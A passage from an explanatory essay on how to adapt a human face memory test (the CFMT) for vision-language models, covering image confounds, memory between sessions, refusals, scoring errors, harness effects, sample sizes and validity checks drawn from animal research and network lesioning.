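| Practice on Bart Simpson | Catches misunderstandings | Carries over, and also checks the answer format |
| Upside-down version | Shows how much depends on upright faces | Easy to run, harder to interpret |

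### Pictures, noise and time

Cropping matters for models because they also identify people from things other than the face, much as B.C. recognised his schoolmates by their jeans. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the faces in well-known photographs of public figures with synthetic ones and asked models who was in the picture. Kimi-K3, a large open model, still named the original person in 62.1 per cent of its responses. It also judged 63.6 per cent of the whole photographs authentic in cases where it had correctly rejected the new face when shown the face alone.

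The three options also need to be matched when testing a model, including on properties of digital images that people rarely notice. If the targets' photographs are slightly larger than the distractors', or more heavily compressed, a model might use that difference to pick out the targets. Tangtartharakul and Storrs resized all their images to 512 by 512 pixels, which removes the size cue.

Gaussian noise is less suitable. Photographs with this kind of speckle are probably rare in training data, so a model could do badly on the last 24 items because it was trained on few pictures like them. A designer can check by asking something easy about the noisy pictures, such as which way the man is facing. If the model can't answer, its face score on those items means little. It is simpler to leave the noisy items out of the main score and make the test harder with distractors who look more like the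 targets.

The three-second exposure has no equivalent for a model, because it receives the whole picture at once. The designer can fix each image's resolution and limit how much the model writes before answering, but neither is the same as limiting how long someone looks. Human norms from the CFMT are therefore only a rough comparison. Timing the model's answers wouldn't help much either, because response speed also depends on the hardware and the network, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework written at Google DeepMind.

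### When the study pictures stay in the input

In an ordinary conversation, the software usually sends the model all the earlier text and images with each new request. A model that has reached the fortieth item of the CFMT may therefore still have all the study pictures in its input, and it can compare them with the three options one feature at a time. In that case, the memory test becomes a matching test, with the same weakness as the Benton test.

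Keeping the earlier items in the input could also let a model identify the targets without having received the study pictures. Targets appear among the options far more often than a typical distractor, so the model could look for the men who appear repeatedly.

The remedy is to hold the study stage and the test in separate sessions, so that the model no longer has the study input when the test begins. If nothing carries over, the model can only guess, so the designer has to state what it may store between sessions. This choice largely determines what the test measures. If the model may save the pictures, the test is still a matching test. If it may save only written notes, the test measures how well it can describe a face and recognise someone from the description. The model could also store the output of a face encoder, a network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers so that pictures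 of the same person get similar lists. The score then mostly reflects the encoder's quality.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Parametric Multimodal User Memory*, give some idea of how much the choice matters. They say that today's AI assistants almost always store memories as text. In their tests on faces, voices and other material, written descriptions recovered as little as 11 per cent of what a dedicated encoder did. They also tried using a vision-language model's internal representation of each picture, which avoids words. With 20 people photographed at different ages, this method found the right person 54 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a face encoder and 5 per cent for guessing. Although the gaps are large, independent figures would be welcome because Li and Shi were arguing for their own memory system, which uses such encoders.

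Changing the form of the material can affect performance on other memory tasks too. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026) describes a task in which a model compares an item's current position with its position a few steps earlier. Presenting the positions as images instead of text could change performance substantially, although the task was otherwise the same.

If a commercial model has a built-in memory feature, the natural choice is to test that feature unchanged and report exactly what it stores. A tester who doesn't know this can't tell whether a good score came from memory or matching.

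### How well models match faces in view

A model that cannot match two photographs of the same man while both are in its input will also do badly on a face memory test, but its poor score won't be evidence about its memory. Existing face benchmarks are useful for checking this because they test matching.

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave open models pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. Each main dataset had 6,000 pairs, and half were matches, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The table compares the best of these models, Qwen2-VL-7B, with a system built only for face recognition.

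| Pairs of photographs | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated face system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures from the web | 93.3 | 99.8 |
| Both from the front | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| One from the front, one in profile | 86.9 | 98.3 |
| Large differences in pose | 75.3 | 92.1 |
| Different ages | 72.0 | 95.5 |
| Thirty years apart | 66.0 | 98.3 |
| Average | 81.1 | 97.3 |

The model did well when the two pictures were alike and much worse when the person's appearance had changed. After correcting for guessing, the model scored about 32 per cent on pairs of pictures taken thirty years apart, and the dedicated system scored about 97 per cent.

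Accuracy also varied with the race of the people pictured. On a separate dataset, Qwen2-VL-7B got 76.7 per cent of pairs right for white faces but only 60.4 per cent for African faces, while the dedicated system scored above 97 per cent for all four groups tested. A CFMT with only white faces could therefore overstate how well such a model recognises people in general.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not test commercial models because of licence restrictions. *Face-Human-Bench* (Qin, Ou and colleagues, 2025) tested some on easier and harder pairs of faces, where guessing again gives 50 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 85.6 per cent, GPT-4V 81.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74.4 and GPT-4o 73.6. When part of the face was covered, GPT-4o scored exactly 50 per cent.

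Developers have since replaced all four of these models, and their successors may be much better. But newer or larger models are not always better at this. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from a later generation than Qwen2-VL-7B and over four times its size, averaged only 70.3 per cent on the pairs in the table.

The scores may also overestimate how well models do with strangers' faces. Many of the pictures show celebrities, and all come from public datasets. A model that recognizes the same actor in both pictures doesn't need to compare them. Kimi-K3 could evidently recognize some people this way, since Bao and colleagues used only public figures it could name from a portrait without any surrounding scene.

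### Describing a face in words

A model that stores written notes may pass a face memory test even if the notes are quite vague. Suppose it writes one note about each of the six targets, such as "narrow jaw, heavy eyebrows, eyes set close together", and each note always fits its target and fits one in ten of the other men. Only one note matters for each of the 18 learning items, and choosing the man who fits it will be right about 90 per cent of the time.

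On the other 54 items, any of the six men may be the target. The chance that a distractor fits at least one of the six notes is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

If the model guesses whenever two or three options fit, the proportion it gets right is

0.53² + (2 × 0.53 × 0.47)/2 + 0.47²/3 ≈ 0.60.

Its total would be about 18 × 0.90 + 54 × 0.60 ≈ 49 out of 72, above the human cutoff of 42. The test only asks for a choice among three faces, so a note that fits one person in ten can be enough to choose correctly, even though it would be too vague to pick a man out of a crowd.

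Whether using notes counts as an alternative route depends on what the designer wants to measure. The notes do come from the face, but a tester who wants to know whether a model can tell apart men whose verbal descriptions are alike would have to treat a score of 49 as a false pass.

The designer can make notes less useful by choosing distractors who fit them. If each note fitted one distractor in three instead of one in ten, the same calculation gives a score of 37 per cent on the 54 later items, barely above guessing. The tester can also check directly whether the model needed more than its notes. After the model has written descriptions of the six men, the tester gives a fresh copy of the model only these descriptions and the test items. If the copy does as well as the original, the descriptions were enough to achieve that score.

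Models readily describe faces in words when asked. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) describes an experiment in which open models rated how similar two faces were and justified the rating. One model, Gemma, gave a pair 0.55 out of 1 and mentioned an oval face shape and high cheekbones, a combination many people have. The justification does not prove that Gemma relied on those features, so the test with a fresh copy is better evidence.

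### A design, step by step

These steps keep as much of the CFMT as possible.

1. **Take new photographs.** Photograph 60 men on several days, from several angles, and never publish the pictures. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets because a model may have met public ones in training. If the model runs on its developer's servers, get an undertaking that the developer will not keep the images or train on them.
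2. **Make ten sets of items.** In each set, six of the men are targets and the other 54 are available as distractors. Each man is a target once. Human volunteers would remember faces from one set to the next, but a model that starts afresh each time will not.
3. **Check the format.** Ask the model to learn a cartoon face and pick it out of three. If it fails, change the instructions before going on.
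4. **Run the study session.** Send three views of each target, and let the model store whatever the rule allows. Write the rule down, including any limit on the length of notes.
5. **Test in new sessions.** Send each item as a separate request, along with the stored memory. Tangtartharakul and Storrs also sent one request per trial, so that earlier trials could not influence later ones. The model then can't learn during the test, as people probably do, but it also can't find the targets by noticing who keeps coming back.
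6. **Rotate the options.** Give every item three times, with the right answer in each position once. A model that always chooses the first face will then score exactly one third.
7. **Turn everything upside down.** Repeat the study session and the test with inverted pictures and an empty memory.
8. **Remove the study stage.** Give the same items to a model that has studied nothing. This is the equivalent of a blind baseline, and the score should be about 33 per cent.
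9. **Put the study pictures back.** Give the items once more with the study pictures in the input, to measure matching.
10. **Test people on the same items.** The old norms belong to different photographs.

The cartoon check can miss refusals, because a model may recognise a cartoon but refuse to recognise a real person. The 18 learning items in each set help to catch these refusals because they reuse the study photographs. A model that has stored the photographs, or has them in its input, should get nearly all of these items right. If it doesn't, the tester should check its replies for refusals.

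The main score should come from the 30 items with new views, which make 300 across the ten sets. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of these right with the study pictures in its input, 62 per cent from its stored notes and 34 per cent with no study. A fresh copy given only the descriptions gets 60 per cent. This model is good at matching faces and the items don't give the answer away, but nearly everything it remembers about the six men is in the descriptions. If it had scored only 55 per cent with the pictures in its input, the tester could not have concluded anything about its memory from a score of 50 per cent with the stored notes.

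### Refusals and faulty scoring

Some developers train their models not to identify real people from their faces, to protect privacy. On a face test, this can look like prosopagnosia. Bao and colleagues showed models a face on its own and asked whether it was a particular public figure. GPT-5.6 answered "no" for 112 of 119 genuine faces. They treat this as refusal rather than a failure of perception, which seems right, since a model that was simply unsure would probably have answered "yes" more often. Answering "no" every time would have given the model a perfect score on the replacement faces, where "no" was correct.

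Asking which of three men appeared earlier is less likely to cause refusals than asking for a name, but it may still cause some. How the tester counts refusals can change the score a lot. If a model declines ten of 72 items and gets 45 right, it scores about 63% when refusals count as errors and 73% when they are excluded.

| Treatment of the ten refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 45/72 = 62.5% |
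| Left out | 45/62 = 72.6% |
| Given the score for guessing | (45 + 10/3)/72 = 67.1% |

Scoring a refusal as a wrong answer treats it as a failure of recognition. Leaving refusals out of the score is too generous if the model declines mainly when an item is difficult. The best solution is to change the prompt until the refusals stop or, if they continue, to report how many there were. Tangtartharakul and Storrs told their models to give a definite answer even when unsure and counted any other reply as wrong, which is reasonable as long as such replies are rare.

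Scores far below chance are a warning that a test may not be measuring the intended ability. In the benchmark by Qin and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro got only 21 per cent right when it had to say whether a face was real or a spoof, such as a printed photograph held up to a camera. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent, so the model was probably either failing to answer or consistently choosing the wrong option. Scores of exactly 50 per cent can be suspicious as well. LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 50.00 per cent on all six sets of pairs that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used, almost certainly because it gave the same answer every time.

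The software that extracts the answers can also make mistakes. If a model replies "It isn't A, whose jaw is wider, so I choose C", a program that takes the first option letter it finds will record A. Qin and colleagues searched each reply for an option letter with a fixed pattern, then passed replies that didn't match to ChatGPT. This recovers the answer from many awkward replies but makes the score depend on a second model, whose readings also need checking.

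An example from software testing shows how large scoring errors can be. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems, and a program scores a model's solutions by running test cases on its code. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had test cases that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore fail about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, despite solving them correctly.

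OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can produce false passes. Reviewing only the failures would miss these, so anyone running a face test should read a random sample of the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong. They should also check the answer key against the original photographs.

### Tools and the software around the model

Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the model can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. Unpublished photographs make a web search for the faces useless, but a model that can run programs might still compare the pictures with a program or install a face encoder. Tangtartharakul and Storrs note that simple image calculations would be enough for many of their own matching tasks, such as comparing the lengths of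 lines.

Even without such tools, scores depend on the *harness*, the software that supplies the model's prompts, manages its memory and collects its answers. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a benchmark of interactive puzzles with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input. A face memory test is especially sensitive to the harness, because what stays in the input determines whether the model has to remember anything.

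Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and people will use them together. They add that human participants should have the same tools. This makes sense for judging how useful a product is, but for a test of one ability, it is better to switch off everything except the permitted memory and separately report the result with all the tools on. If the developer doesn't let testers switch the tools off, the score measures the whole product, and the tester shouldn't describe it as the model's memory for faces.

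### How many items are enough

If a model gets 80 per cent of 72 items right, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 72) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent range runs from about 71 to 89 per cent. This uncertainty comes from the choice of items, since another 72 of the same kind would have been a little easier or harder for this model.

Testers often run a model several times and average the results. This is worthwhile because, as Burnell and colleagues warn, the same system can give very different answers to the same task. But it only reduces the part of the error that comes from such variation:

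standard error = √[(item variance + run variance / number of runs) / number of items]

When the model gets 80 per cent of its answers correct, the two variances add up to 0.16. Suppose 0.12 comes from some items being harder for the model than others, and 0.04 from the model changing its answers between runs.

| Items | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 4.7 points |
| 72 | 10 | 4.2 points |
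| 72 | Unlimited | 4.1 points |
| 144 | 1 | 3.3 points |
| 300 | 1 | 2.3 points |

Doubling the number of items helps more than rerunning the same ones any number of times. Some testers use settings that make a model give the same answer every time, as *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* does. Other researchers can then reproduce the result exactly, but repeated runs will show no variation, which a careless reader could mistake for perfect precision.

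The formula also treats the items as independent, although each of the six men in the CFMT is the target in 12 items. If a model finds one of the men difficult, as the students did, it will score lower on a sixth of the test, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than 4.7 points. Using 60 targets instead of six greatly reduces this problem.

When two models take the same test, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose only the first model is right on ten of the 72 items, and only the second is right on six. The first model leads by four items, or 5.6 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is about √(10 + 6) = 4 items, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

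## What a passed or failed human test shows about an AI model

If a vision-language model scored 60 out of 72 on the CFMT, it would beat the average student by two points, but that wouldn't show that it remembers faces well. Researchers trust the CFMT because scores fall when ordinary people see the faces upside down, because most people with prosopagnosia do badly on it, and because scores correlate with other face tests but hardly at all with IQ. All of this evidence comes from people, so it can't rule out that the model scored 60 in a way no person could.

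### When a score means the same thing in two groups

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set out a condition for carrying a test over from people to models. The condition is called *measurement invariance*. If X is a test-taker's answers, ξ is the ability being measured and g is the test-taker's group, it requires that

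F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, once a tester knows how able someone is, knowing their group says nothing more about how they will answer.

The CFMT probably does not meet this condition even among people, because its white faces put people from other ethnic groups at a disadvantage. Separate norms can largely correct for this if the test measures the same ability in both groups. It is unclear whether the test measures the same ability in a model as in people.

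A simple equation for one item helps to separate the two situations:

score on the item = easiness + loading × ability + luck

An item's *loading* is how strongly it depends on the ability. If grainy photographs are harder for models than for people, only the item's easiness differs, and a tester may be able to adjust for that. If a model instead picks out the targets by how heavily their files are compressed, the item's loading on face memory is close to zero, and no adjustment will make the score a measure of face memory.

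Researchers normally check invariance by estimating the loadings separately in each group, which takes many test-takers, but one model provides only one set of answers. Sühr and colleagues note that there is no agreement on whether a model should count as an individual or as a population that different prompts can sample. Until that is settled, a tester can at least compare which items are hard for the model and which are hard for people. A model that did well on the noisy photographs but badly on the learning items would be doing something very different from the students.

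### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to language models with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean it had died. They think many published claims about the intelligence or personality of AI models are based on the same kind of misreading.

Their main example is a personality test on which people rate statements from 1 to 5. Half-hearted answers can look very human on such a test. Suppose a model answers 4 to everything, and half the statements are reverse-scored, so that a 4 counts as a 2. Its average is

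(4 + 2)/2 = 3,

which is within the range of human averages, 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. The model would seem to have an ordinary personality without having responded to the content of a single statement.

This example is less worrying for tests of ability, because the CFMT has right answers and a model that always picks the first face gets only about a third of them right. But human ability tests have other weaknesses. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers can study a published test, work out a general solution to its problems and write that solution into a program. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, add that human tests are usually short and that they, or close approximations of them, have probably appeared in training data.

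Prunty and colleagues prefer to start from large AI benchmarks and have a language model rate each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each of 18 abilities. A tester can then look for the level at which a system starts to fail, which is more informative than the share of questions it answers correctly. The drawback is that the levels roughly follow how many people could meet each demand. What most adults find easy may be hard for a model, so the scale still relies on an assumption from human testing.

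The title of the paper by Sühr and colleagues goes further than their argument. They accept that comparing models with people on human tests can reveal useful things about what models can do, but they object to assuming that a test measures the same trait in models as in people without validating it again on models. They are right that anyone who interprets a score this way should have to validate the test first. That isn't a good reason to abandon human tests altogether, since a test designed for AI would need the same validation.

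### Whether it matters how a model gets the answer

Burnell and colleagues are more optimistic about comparing models with people. Their framework divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning and memory. Each faculty has its own private tasks, audited by an independent party. The tasks vary in format because a single format can raise or lower scores. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education takes the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the system's result is the percentage of these people it outperforms.

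Burnell and colleagues deliberately take no position on how a system produces its answers. For example, psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory in people, but a machine may have nothing that corresponds to either. The framework therefore measures memory only by how well a system keeps track of information over time.

This neutrality is hard to combine with tasks that isolate one faculty. To isolate memory, a designer has to block other ways of reaching the answer, and deciding what counts as another way involves a claim about how the system reaches it. Burnell and colleagues make such a claim when they refuse to count an internet search as memory.

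For many purposes, a test designer needs only a fairly weak claim about mechanism, which specifies what information the answer must depend on but not how the system uses it. In a face memory test, correct answers should depend on the studied faces, not on hair, a particular photograph or the wording of the question. A tester can check this by changing the input and seeing how the score changes, without knowing how the model works internally.

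These checks don't support Duchaine and Nakayama's stronger claim that the CFMT forces people to use processes specialised for faces. They also don't show how far the ability extends. A model working from short written notes could pass the checks, but it probably couldn't tell two brothers apart.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to test whether an AI system has the same underlying abilities as people, not just whether it gets the right answers. They try to avoid tasks that it could solve through "compensatory strategies". They chose ten abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities according to how people's test scores correlate. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

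The separate scores are more useful than the total, because many combinations of strengths could give a system the same total of 57. But a test that isolates an ability in people may not isolate the same ability in machines. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 models solved problems that researchers had traditionally thought required visual imagery. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The paper attributes their success to reasoning in propositions, which are closer to statements than to pictures. If that is right, correct answers on this test reflect imagery in people but propositional reasoning in these models.

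### What animal and infant research offers

Psychologists who study animals and infants also can't assume that their subjects think like human adults. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends their methods in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. She proposes six principles:

- Watch for the human tendency to see human traits in other things.
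- Run control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
- Vary the test items to see whether success survives.
- Look for the mechanism behind a score.
- Separate a lack of ability from trouble with the task's other demands.
- Study errors, and take negative results seriously.

Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A 1904 study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been using people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping.

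A control experiment can also introduce a fault of its own, and removing the eyebrows from a face test would carry that risk. In a 2007 study, infants who watched a puppet show reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. Another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top in the helping scenes, and found that infants chose whichever puppet appeared with the bouncing. The original study's lead author replied that small changes in the new puppet show might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

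Mitchell's group gave reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a set of puzzles called ConceptARC, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The models had to state the rule as well as produce the answer. When their answer was right, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. The models received each colour as a number, and some of their rules used properties of those numbers, which people never saw.

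A stated rule is a self-report, like F46's remark about haircuts. Mitchell's evidence is stronger because the rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones. The models did badly when they received pictures instead of numbers, but sometimes they stated the right rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid. Those errors are false fails if the test is meant to measure abstract reasoning.

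These methods are easier to use than the other proposals because a tester can rule out a particular shortcut without first deciding whether a machine has a human trait.

### Fifty-one vision tests and the word "deficit"

Between August and November 2024, the researchers who had judged the CFMT unsuitable for vision-language models gave 51 other vision tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty-nine of the tests came from clinical batteries and 22 from experimental psychology. Published norms existed for 24 tests, and the team recruited 60 people online to provide norms for the rest.

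A score counted as a clinically significant deficit if it was more than two standard deviations below the human average. GPT-4o and Claude had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests that could be judged this way, and Gemini on 16. On average, the models did slightly better than people on high-level tests such as naming objects, but much worse at comparing the length or angle of lines and at matching abstract shapes, a pattern that is unusual by human standards. They named separate letters about as well as people did, but did worse than people when the letters overlapped.

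Some of these deficits may be small. If adults average 98 per cent on an easy test, with a standard deviation of 1 point, a model scoring 95 has a deficit. On a test where adults average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, a model can score 61 without having one. Some of the tests also have only five items, so one mistake lowers the score by 20 points.

The tests also differed in format. Most of the naming tasks were in the high-level group, while the other groups relied more on comparing pictures. The researchers acknowledge that models may therefore have done better with objects partly because they are good at naming things.

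There is good evidence that at least some of the trouble is with vision. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested models from three families on the same kind of grid, with cells shown either as text symbols or as filled squares. Scores were between 34 and 54 points lower with the squares, on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed cells and false ones. The models evidently understood the task, so misread instructions don't explain the gap. The text-symbol version is a control, like the bicycle memory test for face-blind children.

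Even so, "deficit" suggests too much. If a patient couldn't compare two lines, a neurologist would expect them to have trouble with more complicated shapes too, and would look for an injury or a developmental problem. These models recognised objects without being good at the simpler tasks. It is more accurate to say that they scored below the human norm, because that doesn't carry over expectations based on patients.

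Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of tests with current models, and the 2024 results are weak evidence of how those models would perform. Researchers have tested newer models on narrower tasks. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) covers models up to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on Gestalt grouping, which is seeing separate elements as belonging together. As its title suggests, a model can become more accurate without becoming more like a person. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) uses altered versions of classic visual illusions with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others. If the lines in an altered illusion really differ in length, a model that still calls them equal is probably recalling the original illusion instead of using the picture.

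### Inversion effects in networks

Researchers can test a machine for an inversion effect, as Duchaine and Nakayama did with students, and can also control what the machine has seen before. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) gave neural networks different amounts of experience with faces. More experience with upright faces from one group produced a larger inversion effect and a larger disadvantage with faces from other groups.

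An inversion effect in a model would therefore suggest that it relies on something it learned from upright faces rather than on cues that inversion doesn't change, such as file compression. But a model that handles all upside-down pictures badly would show the same drop in accuracy, so a tester also needs to invert cars or other objects.

The lack of an effect is even harder to interpret. A model that was trained on rotated pictures, or that has a tool to turn them the right way up, could recognise faces well in either orientation. Duchaine and Nakayama could treat a small drop as a warning because people see almost all faces upright, and that isn't true of every model.

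With an open network, researchers can also look at its internal responses. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* does this with the Thatcher effect. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes a face look grotesque, but people hardly notice the change when the whole face is upside down. If d is the difference between a network's responses to the normal face and the altered one, the index is

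(d upright − d inverted) / (d upright + d inverted).

If two pictures differ by 6 when upright and by 3 when inverted, the index is (6 − 3)/(6 + 3) ≈ 0.33. In people the index is positive. A system that only recorded the brightness of each pixel would score zero, because turning both pictures over leaves the difference between them unchanged. A positive index therefore rules out simple pixel-by-pixel matching.

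The result can depend on which layer of the network researchers examine. *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* reports a clear inversion effect in one layer of a model and little or none in another. If the model's answers come mainly from the layer with little or no effect, the inversion effect in the other layer does little to explain the test score.

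A network that resembles people on one measure also doesn't necessarily work as they do. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, found that two networks trained to identify faces responded more to changes in the spacing of features than to replaced eyes or mouths. Psychologists have long treated sensitivity to spacing as a mark of human expertise with faces. But *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports that networks based on different theories often make indistinguishable predictions about randomly chosen faces. The researchers therefore picked pairs of faces on which six networks disagreed, and asked 864 people how different the faces looked. Networks trained to identify faces were among those that best matched people's answers, but so were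 networks trained to classify objects.

### Switching off part of a network

Studying patients with brain damage helped psychologists separate abilities, and researchers can imitate such damage by disabling parts of a network. They would use one set of pictures to find the units that contribute most to face recognition, switch those units off, and test the network on new pictures. The invented figures below show what a clear result would look like.

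| What is switched off | Face memory | Car memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 80% |
| Units important for faces | 45% | 78% |
| The same number of random units | 83% | 79% |
| Units important for cars | 82% | 50% |

This would show that the face score depends on parts of the network that hardly affect the car score. The evidence would be similar to that from F46, who did well with objects but failed the CFMT, except that here the researcher has caused the loss and can reverse it.

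If disabling some of a model's units lowers its score on faces but not on cars, those units may detect skin texture rather than recognise people. Disabling units can also disrupt later parts of the network by giving them inputs unlike any they received in training. If other units can take over, the score may hardly fall even though the model normally uses the disabled ones to recognise faces.

The method also requires access to the model's internals and a target that researchers can locate there. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that such work has mainly found mechanisms for narrow targets, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. He considers the evidence for complex abilities such as reasoning to be fragmentary.

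Researchers who train their own networks could avoid some of these problems by training one on objects but no faces. Sühr and colleagues count control over training data among the advantages of studying machines. Such a network would be face-blind, and the researchers would know its full training history. If it passed the face test, that would show that the test can be passed without the ability it is meant to isolate. If it failed, the researchers would know only that this network had not found another way to pass, and a larger commercial model still might.

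### Correlations across many models

Freiesleben proposes using many models the way psychologists use many people. A researcher first writes down a *nomological network*, a map of how the target ability should relate to other abilities, then tests many models on all of them. For face memory, the map might predict a high correlation with face matching, a lower one with memory for cars and almost none with chemistry. This is much easier with models than with people, who get tired.

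If the correlations don't match the map, either the test or the map may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the scores. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because AI benchmarks are rarely well validated. But a map drawn from human psychology could also be wrong about machines. In people, chemistry scores have little to do with memory for faces, but a developer who spends more on training may improve a model's performance on both.

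Sühr and colleagues raise this as a general objection to correlations between benchmarks, which may reflect little more than model size and the amount of training data. Suppose that face memory and chemistry each correlate at 0.8 with the computing power used in training and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate at

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

If face memory and face matching correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.8 with computing power, the correlation that remains after allowing for it is

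(0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.44.

The raw figure of 0.80 is weaker convergent evidence than it looks, because about half of it disappears. Developers don't always publish how much computing power they used, so testers will often have to estimate it or compare models of similar size.

Models are also less independent of one another than people are. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, many of them derived from a few originals. A hundred variants of five models provide far less evidence than a hundred separately trained ones, and a correlation across them may mostly reflect differences between the five original models. Repeating the analysis with one model family left out each time shows whether the result depends on any single family.

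Even a well-supported correlation describes differences between models, not how any one of them reached its answers, and a newly released model may work differently from all of them. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular model should also check whether its score predicts how well it does the task they need. For a model meant to recognise family members in a home, this means testing it on new photographs taken weeks later, with different haircuts and poor light.
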